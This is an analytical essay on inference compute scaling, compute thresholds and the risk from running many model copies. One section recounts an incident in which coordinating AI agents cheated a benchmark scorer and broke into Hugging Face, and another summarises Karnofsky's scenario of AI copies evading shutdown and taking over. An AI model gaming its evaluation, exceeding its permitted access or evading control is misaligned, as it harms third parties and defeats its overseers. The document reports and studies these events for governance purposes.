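A model generates its answer token by token, and each token takes about two FLOP per parameter. Using more compute on a task therefore mostly means having the model generate and process more tokens. People do this in three ways and often combine them.

- Longer reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can split a problem up, notice a mistake and start again.
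- Many attempts with selection. The model tries the task many times, and a test, another model or a vote picks the answer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. Somebody or something then has to recognise it.
- Agents. The model works in many steps with tools such as a command line, reading each result before it decides what to do next. When the record grows too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary, and the work can go on for hours.

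Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call lengthening a single attempt sequential scaling and making more attempts parallel scaling. In their model, as often in experiments, accuracy rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much inference compute can improve a trained model's performance. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the program's final network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, about the level of a human professional. With a search that called the same network thousands of times, the rating was 5,185. The best humans are in the low 3,000s. Most other tasks probably gain less, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner.

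### Exchange rates between inference and training

Toby Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The last term counts only the increase over the normal amount of inference per task. The result is the size of the pre-training run that would give about the same performance without the increase. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, ten times the inference is worth about five times the pre-training. Ord's example is a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gets 10,000 times the normal inference:

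- The training compute is 24 orders of magnitude.
- The factor of 10,000 is 4 orders of magnitude, and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.
- The sum is 26.8, and 10^26.8 is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Ord rounds this to 10²⁷. Both figures exceed the estimate for Grok 4, which used 500 times as much training compute as this model. But the 0.7 is uncertain. The research that Ord cites found that using 10 times as much inference was often worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. At those rates, the same model would match a training run of between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

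Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* gives one rate for most tasks and another for mathematics and coding. The table applies all three rates to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Extra inference per task | Training compute it replaces | Run that the model then matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10,000× | about 630× | about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100× to 1,000× | about 100× | about 10²⁶ FLOP |
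| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP |

The rates per order of magnitude are similar, roughly 0.5 to 1 in every row. The rows differ mainly in how much inference can be added before performance stops improving. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks stop improving after two or three orders of magnitude, so part of Ord's 10,000-fold increase would have no effect on them, and his model would perform like one from a 10²⁶ run. (They work through a similar case, in which inference rises from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP. They count this as three orders of magnitude instead of four, but their answer of 10²⁶ still holds because of the plateau.) The model could pass 10²⁷ only in mathematics and coding, and only with ten to a hundred times more inference than Ord assumes.

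All these rates come from research done in 2023 or earlier, before developers trained models specifically to reason at length. The ceilings have probably changed since then. OpenAI's o3, for instance, could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

### Token budgets and hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how extra inference affects models' ability to hack, which could be dangerous. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports tests of models released before and during November 2025 on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, far beyond the usual limit.

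About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. An attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Success rates also rose for older models, but by less. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to measure the success rates precisely, though enough to show the trend.

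AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. It estimates that frontier models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Using 20 times as many tokens therefore made the horizon about seven times as long. By Ord's rule, the same increase in tokens would be equivalent to using about eight times as much training compute.

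The 14 hours may be an extrapolation, because as of May 2026 the longest task in this AISI set took a human 12 hours. Tests on a longer exercise support the same conclusion, though. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break completely into The Last Ones, a simulated network, and no model AISI tested did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Part of the apparent trade-off between training and inference compute is just that longer tasks take more work. AISI compared 289 software and hacking tasks and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose nearly in proportion to the time a human would take. An hour-long task took millions of tokens. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost. By that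 definition, a model that needs 50 million tokens for a 14-hour task may not be replacing training with inference, because it may already have the ability and need the compute only to use it. The distinction matters less to a regulator, because someone who has the model but not the chips can't complete the task either way.

### Where extra compute stops helping

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside hacking. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right (or, in medicine, its score), and in the other five it received none. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the highest that evaluators usually allow to the one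 used in this study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
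| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks mean little, since the usual budgets were already large. But the models also gained almost nothing on HealthBench, where the budget rose more than 600-fold. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. On the hacking tasks, all ten models for which McFadyen and colleagues had data were still improving at 50 million tokens.

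Extra compute seems to help most when the agent can check its own work. A coding agent can run tests, but a model giving medical advice in a conversation has no similar way to check that the advice was good. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmissions added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Users who don't know the answer can't provide that feedback.

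Ord points out that if performance rises with inference compute, someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon, could get it from more models. The benchmark results make that more plausible for hacking, where it is clear whether an attempt worked, than for biological weapons, where checking a design may take a laboratory.

A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will probably succeed at least once in a hundred attempts, but more attempts won't help with a task it has no chance of completing. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before 100 million tokens, apparently because the later stages were too hard for it. Newer models generally gain more than older ones from a bigger budget, but Ord's formula doesn't account for this because it uses 0.7 for every model.

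Inference therefore works partly as a complement to training. A model needs good training before it can use a large inference budget well, and good training can make a large budget unnecessary. In May 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. However, a small recent model may use a large budget better than a big old one, because much of the skill of working for a long time comes from reinforcement learning, which can take little compute compared with pre-training.

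### Ten thousand times the compute, one ten-thousandth of the tasks

The number of tasks that a stock of chips can do equals its total compute divided by the compute per task, so if the compute per task rises 10,000-fold, the same stock can do one ten-thousandth as many tasks. For example, an actor might have 100,000 H100e running at 40% of their peak and a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Such a model has about 91 billion parameters, so each token takes about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

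- The chips perform about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.
- A task of 10,000 tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the chips can do about 3.7 billion such tasks a day.
- With 10,000 times the compute, a task takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the chips can do about 370,000 a day.

Each of the larger tasks occupies one chip for a little over six hours. Real chips would do worse in both cases, because they rarely reach 40% of their peak when generating text, but the ratio between the two numbers would stay the same.

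In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord says that a model using 100 times as much inference can do only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model from a larger training run. His appendix suggests that this overstates the difference, because a larger run usually produces a larger model, which uses more compute per token. Ten times the training compute means about three times the parameters, so the figure for his 100-fold case should be nearer 5%. In the example above, the model from a 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would have about 25 times as many parameters as the small one, and the small model with heavy inference would do about 1/400 as many tasks.

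Whether heavy inference takes less compute than training a larger model depends on the number of tasks. Training the larger model would take the holder's 100,000 chips about three months. In that time, the same chips could run the small model on about 34 million tasks at 10,000 times the normal compute. A company that serves millions of customers every day should train the larger model, but someone with a few thousand important tasks would use far less compute by running the small model.

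### Whether the cost lasts

High inference costs might limit how much people use a dangerous ability, but how long that protection would last is disputed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, to calculate what the agents cost per hour of human work they replace. At their most efficient, they cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks it failed half the time. Ord concluded in December 2025 that costs per hour were probably rising along with the length of the tasks, though he had data on few models and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's were too high.

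Redwood Research came to the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one frontier model to the next, measured on tasks of the length that each model completes with a 50% success rate. Even when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of what a human would cost, the length of task that models could handle doubled about every three months.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's published results that it takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. If so, developers will soon find further reinforcement learning too expensive, and most further gains from reasoning models will need more tokens per task. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

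Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities are often expensive to use at first but doubts that they stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Because GPT-5.2 charged more per token, the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also calls Ord's reinforcement learning data thin, since he read the slopes off a chart without numbers on its horizontal axis.

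Epoch AI seems to have the stronger argument for any fixed ability, though it admits that the trend may partly reflect small models doing unusually well on benchmarks. If cost falls 5 to 10 times a year, a 10,000-fold extra cost would disappear in four to six years. High cost therefore delays the wide use of an ability for a few years at most. A fixed inference allowance also provides more ability every year, just as a fixed limit on training runs allows better models as methods improve.

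### Inference that trains the next model

Inference at deployment helps only with the task at hand, but developers also use inference to generate synthetic training data. In mathematics and programming, a checker can keep only the proofs and programs that work, and the next model, trained on them, can then do some of the same tasks without the long reasoning.

In each round of training, AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself using search, and its network then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. A better network made the search better, so each round started from a higher level. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final network was rated 3,055 without any search, which shows how much of the gain had passed into the network itself. Ord thinks language models might improve in the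 same way, but he noted in October 2025 that no developer was known to have made this work for them.

Inference during training supports the largest-run view, provided that the law counts it in the compute of the model that learns from it, as the EU does for synthetic data. This compute is used only once, and the resulting ability stays in the model's parameters. Inference at deployment supports the part of the aggregate view concerned with running models, because the ability it adds lasts only as long as the holder keeps paying for chips.

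Regulators would have difficulty telling a data center that generates programs for customers from one that generates programs for a training set, because the chips do the same work and only the destination of the output differs. If a law gave out separate allowances for training and inference, holders could use their inference allowances for much of the work of training unless someone tracked the outputs.

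### What compute thresholds leave out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI, and finds that none of them places any obligation on inference. The one partial exception is the EU's Code of Practice, which details what the Act requires for the most advanced models and, Ord notes, asks developers to account for inference compute. This helps only with models the rules already cover, so it would not address a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

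Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total, which would put this model over the EU's threshold. Ord objects that whether a model crosses the threshold would then depend partly on how people use it. A model could cross the threshold through use without its developer ever knowing, particularly if anyone can download it. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He admits that this would make the rules more complicated.

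The first version of Ord's paper said that inference scaling would break training-compute thresholds. The October 2025 version says that it complicates them, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, and those models also benefit from extra inference. The later view seems fairer for thresholds used as a first filter. For a limit on the size of training runs, inference scaling adds to the problems that better methods already cause.

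Ansari also lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Commercial technology exists for fifteen of them, but he rates none as adequate against a determined state that runs the models itself.

### A small model with a large inference allowance

Suppose governments limit training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and let companies trade inference allowances. A company with the 10²⁴ FLOP model from the earlier example buys enough allowances to run 100,000 H100e. Those chips could have trained the model in about three and a half hours. The company would be judged harmless by its largest run, which is a tenth of the limit.

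On most tasks, the exchange rates suggest that it could still match a model trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit. On checkable tasks such as coding, it might match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP or more. The company would need to have trained the model well for long work, and the extra compute would help little on tasks where nobody can check the answer. These are rough equivalents, and no published test has run a model this small with 10,000 times its usual inference compute on dangerous tasks.

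The size of the allowance has a limited effect on the ability a holder can reach on each task. At 10,000 times the normal compute, a task needs one chip for about six hours, so a holder with 1,000 chips could match the company's level of ability on about 3,700 tasks a day. Most of the company's other 99,000 chips would let it do more tasks rather than harder ones, because performance on each task flattens out. They would also let it run many copies at once, which is a separate source of risk. A single task needs many chips only at a million times the normal compute, where it takes about 640 chip-hours and performance in mathematics and coding may still improve.

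So a limit on inference allowances would restrict how often a holder can use an amplified ability much more than whether it has the ability. If the company instead used its chips for training, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two weeks, and the resulting model would take little compute to run. A regulator who lets a small developer buy a large inference allowance is therefore relying on the limit on training runs to hold and on being able to tell inference from training.

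If inference compute can substitute for training compute, risk depends on the highest effective compute that any actor can bring to a task. Effective compute is a model's training compute, adjusted for how much inference it can usefully run per task.

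## Risk from running many copies of one model

Some people think the main danger comes from running many copies of a model at once, which anyone with a large inference allowance can do. Raising and educating one skilled person takes decades, but once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The developer already has a large number of chips because it needed them for training.

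Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, worked out what this could mean in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do from a computer, and he adapted his inputs from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra:

- The system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train.
- One copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run.
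- 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The compute that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. None of the copies needs to be cleverer than a person. If they worked together against humanity, Karnofsky argues, they could earn money, rent more servers, recruit human allies and settle somewhere that nobody could switch them off. (He leaves aside why AI systems would do this and asks only whether they could win.)

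In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027. Fortune (2026) repeats the essay's image of a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The two figures are consistent, since five million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much work as 50 million people.

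### The formula, worked for OpenAI

The number of copies that a holder can run at once is a simple division:

Copies = inference compute ÷ compute per copy

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated OpenAI's inference compute in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. According to *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, a summary of their article by Fighter's World, OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used about 40% of them for inference, or roughly 480,000 H100s performing 10²⁵ FLOP a day. (40% of 1.1 million is 440,000, so one of the inputs is probably rounded.) The daily total works out to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or 12% of its 8-bit peak, well below the 40% of peak in the earlier examples.

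The compute needed to run one copy is the number of tokens it generates per second times the FLOP per token. The summary's range for the FLOP per token starts at 10¹¹, and a large model could plausibly need ten times that. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blogger's estimate on 01.me, assumes that a digital worker generates about 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or about 100 tokens per second.

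- One copy needs 100 × 10¹¹ = 10¹³ FLOP per second.
- OpenAI's inference chips perform 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second.
- 1.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12 million copies at once.

At 10¹² FLOP per token, the estimate falls to 1.2 million. OpenAI had more chips by the end of 2025. If half of them ran inference, as the figures for that year suggest, both estimates would rise by about 80%.

Most published estimates are of workers rather than copies. A copy runs all week and a person works about 40 hours, so one copy works as many hours as four or five people. Epoch AI divides the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the tokens that a person processes in a working day of reading, thinking and writing. The result is 7 million workers, though the article's abstract gives "tens of millions". Milkweed's *Compute as People* starts from the prices that developers charge and estimates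 that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. The table applies each assumption to the same 480,000 chips.

| Assumption | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| 01.me's tokens per month, at 10¹¹ FLOP each | about 52 million |
| 01.me's tokens per month, at 10¹² FLOP each | about 5 million |
| Epoch AI's tokens per working day | 7 million |
| Milkweed's half an H100-hour per hour of work | about 4 million |

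The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because nobody outside OpenAI knows the compute per token. They also count only the work that models can already do. 01.me puts the total for the whole world at 6.8 million in early 2026, but one of its methods counts how many workers customers could pay for with the roughly $90 billion a year they spend, which is a poor guide to how many the chips could run.

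All these numbers fall when copies use more inference. If copies make 100 attempts at each step, or reason 100 times longer, the same chips do the work of a hundredth as many workers. AISI's hacking tests budget 50 million tokens for 14 hours of human work on tasks near the limit of what models can do. That is about 1,000 tokens for each second of human work, ten times what 01.me assumes. At that rate, the 52 million workers would become about 5 million, and at the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's example, they would become about 5,000. So a developer can't have the largest population and the most capable copies at the same time.

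### Checking Karnofsky's and Amodei's numbers

Karnofsky's division is correct, and his guess about the compute needed to run each copy has held up well. A copy that generates 100 tokens a second at 10¹² FLOP per token uses the 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that he assumed. His number of copies is so large because he assumed a training run 2,000 times the size of the estimate for Grok 4. The same division for Grok 4's run gives about 160,000 copies for a year. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, at 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, could have run about 40 million of his copies.

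Karnofsky was describing a system built around 2036, so none of this refutes him. But 10³⁰ FLOP is ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available by then, and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a tenth of its central estimate for running the system. With the report's figures of 10²⁹ FLOP and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the training compute would run about 3 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that the report's central case involves a much larger training run, which would allow more copies, but later.

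The two inputs to the simple division are also linked, because larger runs usually produce larger models, which take more compute to run. Under the scaling rules in the section on the largest training run, a model with N parameters takes 120 × N² FLOP to train and 2 × N to generate a token, so its training compute could generate 60 × N tokens. A run 10,000 times larger therefore supports only 100 times as many copies. Under these rules, the compute from a run of 10³⁰ FLOP could run about 8 million of 01.me's workers for a year. Developers might be able to run many more by distilling the large model into a small one, and nobody has enough text for a run of that size under these rules. Still, several hundred million looks like the high end of the range.

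Amodei's "millions" of copies requires less generous assumptions. If a person thinks at about 5 tokens a second, the copies he describes would each generate 50 to 500. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, the minimum that Josh You gave for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, could run between 100,000 and 10 million of them, depending on the speed and the FLOP per token. A cluster several times larger could run a million on all but the most compute-intensive assumptions. These estimates are based on present models, but Amodei is describing a much better one, and nobody knows how much compute a copy of it would need.

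### Tasks that more copies can and cannot do

Running millions of copies of a model is dangerous only if the copies can do something dangerous. Suppose every copy attempts the same hard task, and each has an independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as for n independent attempts by one copy. If p is one in a million, a million copies have a 63% chance of at least one success, and if p is zero they have none. An evaluator who sees a model fail a few hundred times can't tell these two cases apart, and so can't rule out that millions of copies would succeed.

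Copies help more when a task splits into parts. A model that completes two-hour tasks 80% of the time could attempt a 20-hour job as ten two-hour parts. If ten copies each do one part, all ten parts come out right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If five copies try each part, fifty in total, and a test picks out a correct result, a part fails only when all five copies fail, and the whole job succeeds 99.7% of the time. This works only if a person or one of the copies knows how to divide the job and every part has a reliable test.

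Work that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra copies can speed up a project, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If 5% of a project can't be split, a thousand copies finish it about 20 times faster than one copy, and a million copies are barely faster than a thousand. This limit matters little for making a million fraudulent phone calls, which don't depend on each other, but it matters a good deal for designing a weapon, where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

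Everything above assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model in the example fails at 20% of tasks because it can never do them. The job then succeeds 11% of the time, whether five copies or five thousand try each part. Real models fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared failures. Shared weaknesses also help defenders, since a filter that catches one copy will probably catch the others, but a hidden fault in the model's behaviour will be present in every copy.

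### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on many copies acting together comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone. But agents found a way to communicate and ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

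OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at the company by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research. (Cotra is the author of the report that Karnofsky used.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own account. Together they give this course of events:

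- 7 July: OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.
- 8 July: An agent whose task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that other agents also used. Within three hours 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages there.
- 9 and 10 July: The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. They assumed that the scorer would reject strings obtained this way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it.
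- 11 July: One agent found a way into Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of others dropped what they were doing and joined in.
- 12 and 13 July: Many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest.
- 19 and 20 July: An alert led OpenAI to the activity, and the company connected it with the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

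Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

### What the incident shows about numbers

Several achievements probably required more than one agent. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never learns how that answer is scored. Some agents used the message board to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others after they had stopped, at some risk to their own tasks. Even a very capable agent could not have done that alone. Agents also passed on their notes. The agent that started the board handed its work to a copy with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. OpenAI's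 limit on each agent's compute therefore did not cap how much the group could use on one problem.

Single agents made the main discoveries, which then spread to the others. One agent found the first way into Hugging Face, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours soon took part in the attack. This is the pattern to expect if each agent has a small chance of making a discovery and all the others can use it.

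The agents coordinated, but clumsily, and OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". While it was active, the agent with the large budget sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents developed rules for claiming shared resources and for telling each other to wait, and eventually a way to sign messages. They also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did.

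The agents also shared a mistaken assumption. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, says that they had a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked for several days because they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores. The agents could not easily discover the error, because an agent that submitted its string stopped running before it could learn the result. Shared parameters may help explain why so many agents made the same mistake, but agents had also read the same paper about ExploitGym and passed the assumption on to newcomers.

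The incident is weaker evidence on whether more agents can make up for a lack of ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so p was probably zero for many of these tasks, and adding agents would not have helped. The agents attacked something else instead, so a group that can't do its task may still be able to do a great deal of damage.

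The underlying model also mattered, but not obviously because of its size. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent's chance of taking part could also rise with the difficulty of its task and the number of reasoning tokens it used. The 95% share doesn't by itself show that agents running the internal model were more likely to join, since the share also depends on how many agents ran each model.

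The 1,200 agents used very little compute. Under the assumptions above, one H100 generates at least 240 tokens a second, which is probably more than a single agent needs. Even if each agent had used a whole chip, together they would have used less than 0.1% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A cap on the world's total compute, or on OpenAI's, could not have prevented this incident unless it had been extremely low.

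This was a single incident, and nobody ran the comparisons needed to tell whether 100 agents would have got as far, whether 1,200 copies of a weaker model would have, or what the same agents would have done without the message board. Wijk and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the coordination served the agents' goals and how much distracted from them. They could not run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they worry that those copies exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

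OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in a later test that used the instructions and software of its public products. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot". Both descriptions can be right. The incident shows that copies can organise themselves without anyone telling them to and that a thousand are enough to do harm, but it is not evidence about what a million would do.

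### One controller or a thousand

Suppose a million copies of a capable model are running. In one case a single company directs them all, and in the other a thousand companies direct a thousand copies each. The total compute is the same, so the simple aggregate measure gives both cases the same risk. Suppose also that each company independently has a 1% chance of turning its copies to some harmful purpose. The 1% is invented, but the comparison works for any small number.

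| Kind of harm | One controller | A thousand controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with every misused copy | 10,000 misused copies on average | 10,000 misused copies on average |
| Needs 100,000 copies working together | 1% chance | almost no chance |
| Needs only 1,000 copies | 1% chance | over 99.99% chance |

Fraud, spam and break-ins at badly protected firms belong in the first row. Each incident takes few copies and the damage adds up, so these harms grow with the total number of copies in use. Ordinary mistakes do too, because a copy that makes a serious error once in a thousand working days does so whoever runs it.

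Some harms need one large organised effort, such as an attack that overwhelms the defenders of a whole country's networks or an attempt to seize power. The risk of these harms depends on the size of the largest single population of copies. The third row covers harms that a small group of copies can cause. For these, the number of actors who have the model matters far more than the number of copies each one runs.

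Power can become concentrated without anybody committing a crime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Rulers and company heads have always needed soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse to go along, and someone with enough obedient copies would need fewer of them. This harm depends on how many copies the largest controller has relative to its rivals. A million copies give a controller great power if its nearest rival has a thousand, and much less if four rivals have a million each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, so neither was close to dominating the other. Copies that do AI research could change this quickly, because one developer's copies might outnumber the thousands to tens of thousands of people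 who, according to *Counting AGIs*, have driven recent progress.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many controllers would not protect people if AI systems have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate with each other. In that case, it doesn't matter which company runs which copies. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes. He adds that keeping the number of copies low would not be enough while the chips exist, because anyone who can rent a lot of computing power could start a large population, and so could a single AI system that broke into enough servers. On this argument, even the risk of takeover depends on total compute, including chips now used for other things.

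The disagreement depends on whether copies under different controllers would work together. The Hugging Face incident makes this a little more plausible, since agents with separate tasks cooperated within hours without being told to, and copies of a second model joined them. But the agents all belonged to one company and shared one internal service, they were trying to pass a test, and some refused to take part in the attack. For now, the largest population under one controller seems the better measure of risk. That would change if models from different companies could easily communicate and shared goals.

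Copies of one model may also not be independent because they share its faults. If a thousand companies run the same model, a hidden fault that appears under certain conditions may make all million copies go wrong together. This is why Kokotajlo counts models. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three best systems, he says, "basically 10 minds" decide almost everything. In the incident, OpenAI ran all the agents but directed none of their joint work, so ownership was a poor guide to who was in control. Only a few percent of the agents it had launched acted together, and better isolation would have made that group smaller with the same number of chips.

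If the danger comes from many copies running at once, risk depends on how many copies of a sufficiently capable model can act together under one controller. That number is at most the controller's inference compute divided by the compute each copy uses.

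## Risk from more actors reaching a dangerous capability

When a few copies of a model are enough to cause a harm, the number of actors who control a capable enough model matters more than the number of chips the largest actor has.

Diffusion is the spread of a given capability to more actors over time. To judge its risk, one first has to choose a danger level, meaning a capability that would let a single actor cause a catastrophe, and then count the actors who have reached it. The count depends on how compute is divided as well as on how much there is. Suppose that reaching the danger level takes a training run that would keep 4,000 H100e busy for a year. A stock of 160,000 H100e could then give very different counts:

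- If one company holds all the chips, one actor can reach the danger level within a year.
- If forty companies hold 4,000 each, forty can.
- If 160 companies hold 1,000 each, none can, because each would need four years.

Total compute is the same in each case. If the single company in the first case doubled its chips, total compute would double, but the number of actors reaching the dangerous capability would still be one. Total compute is therefore a poor guide to the risk from diffusion, though people usually treat that risk as part of the aggregate view because it concerns everyone and not just the leader.

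### Two effects of cheaper training

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to chips that provide more FLOP per dollar and algorithms that need fewer FLOP for the same performance. FLOP per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, the FLOP needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates make a given accuracy about 3.6 times cheaper to reach each year.

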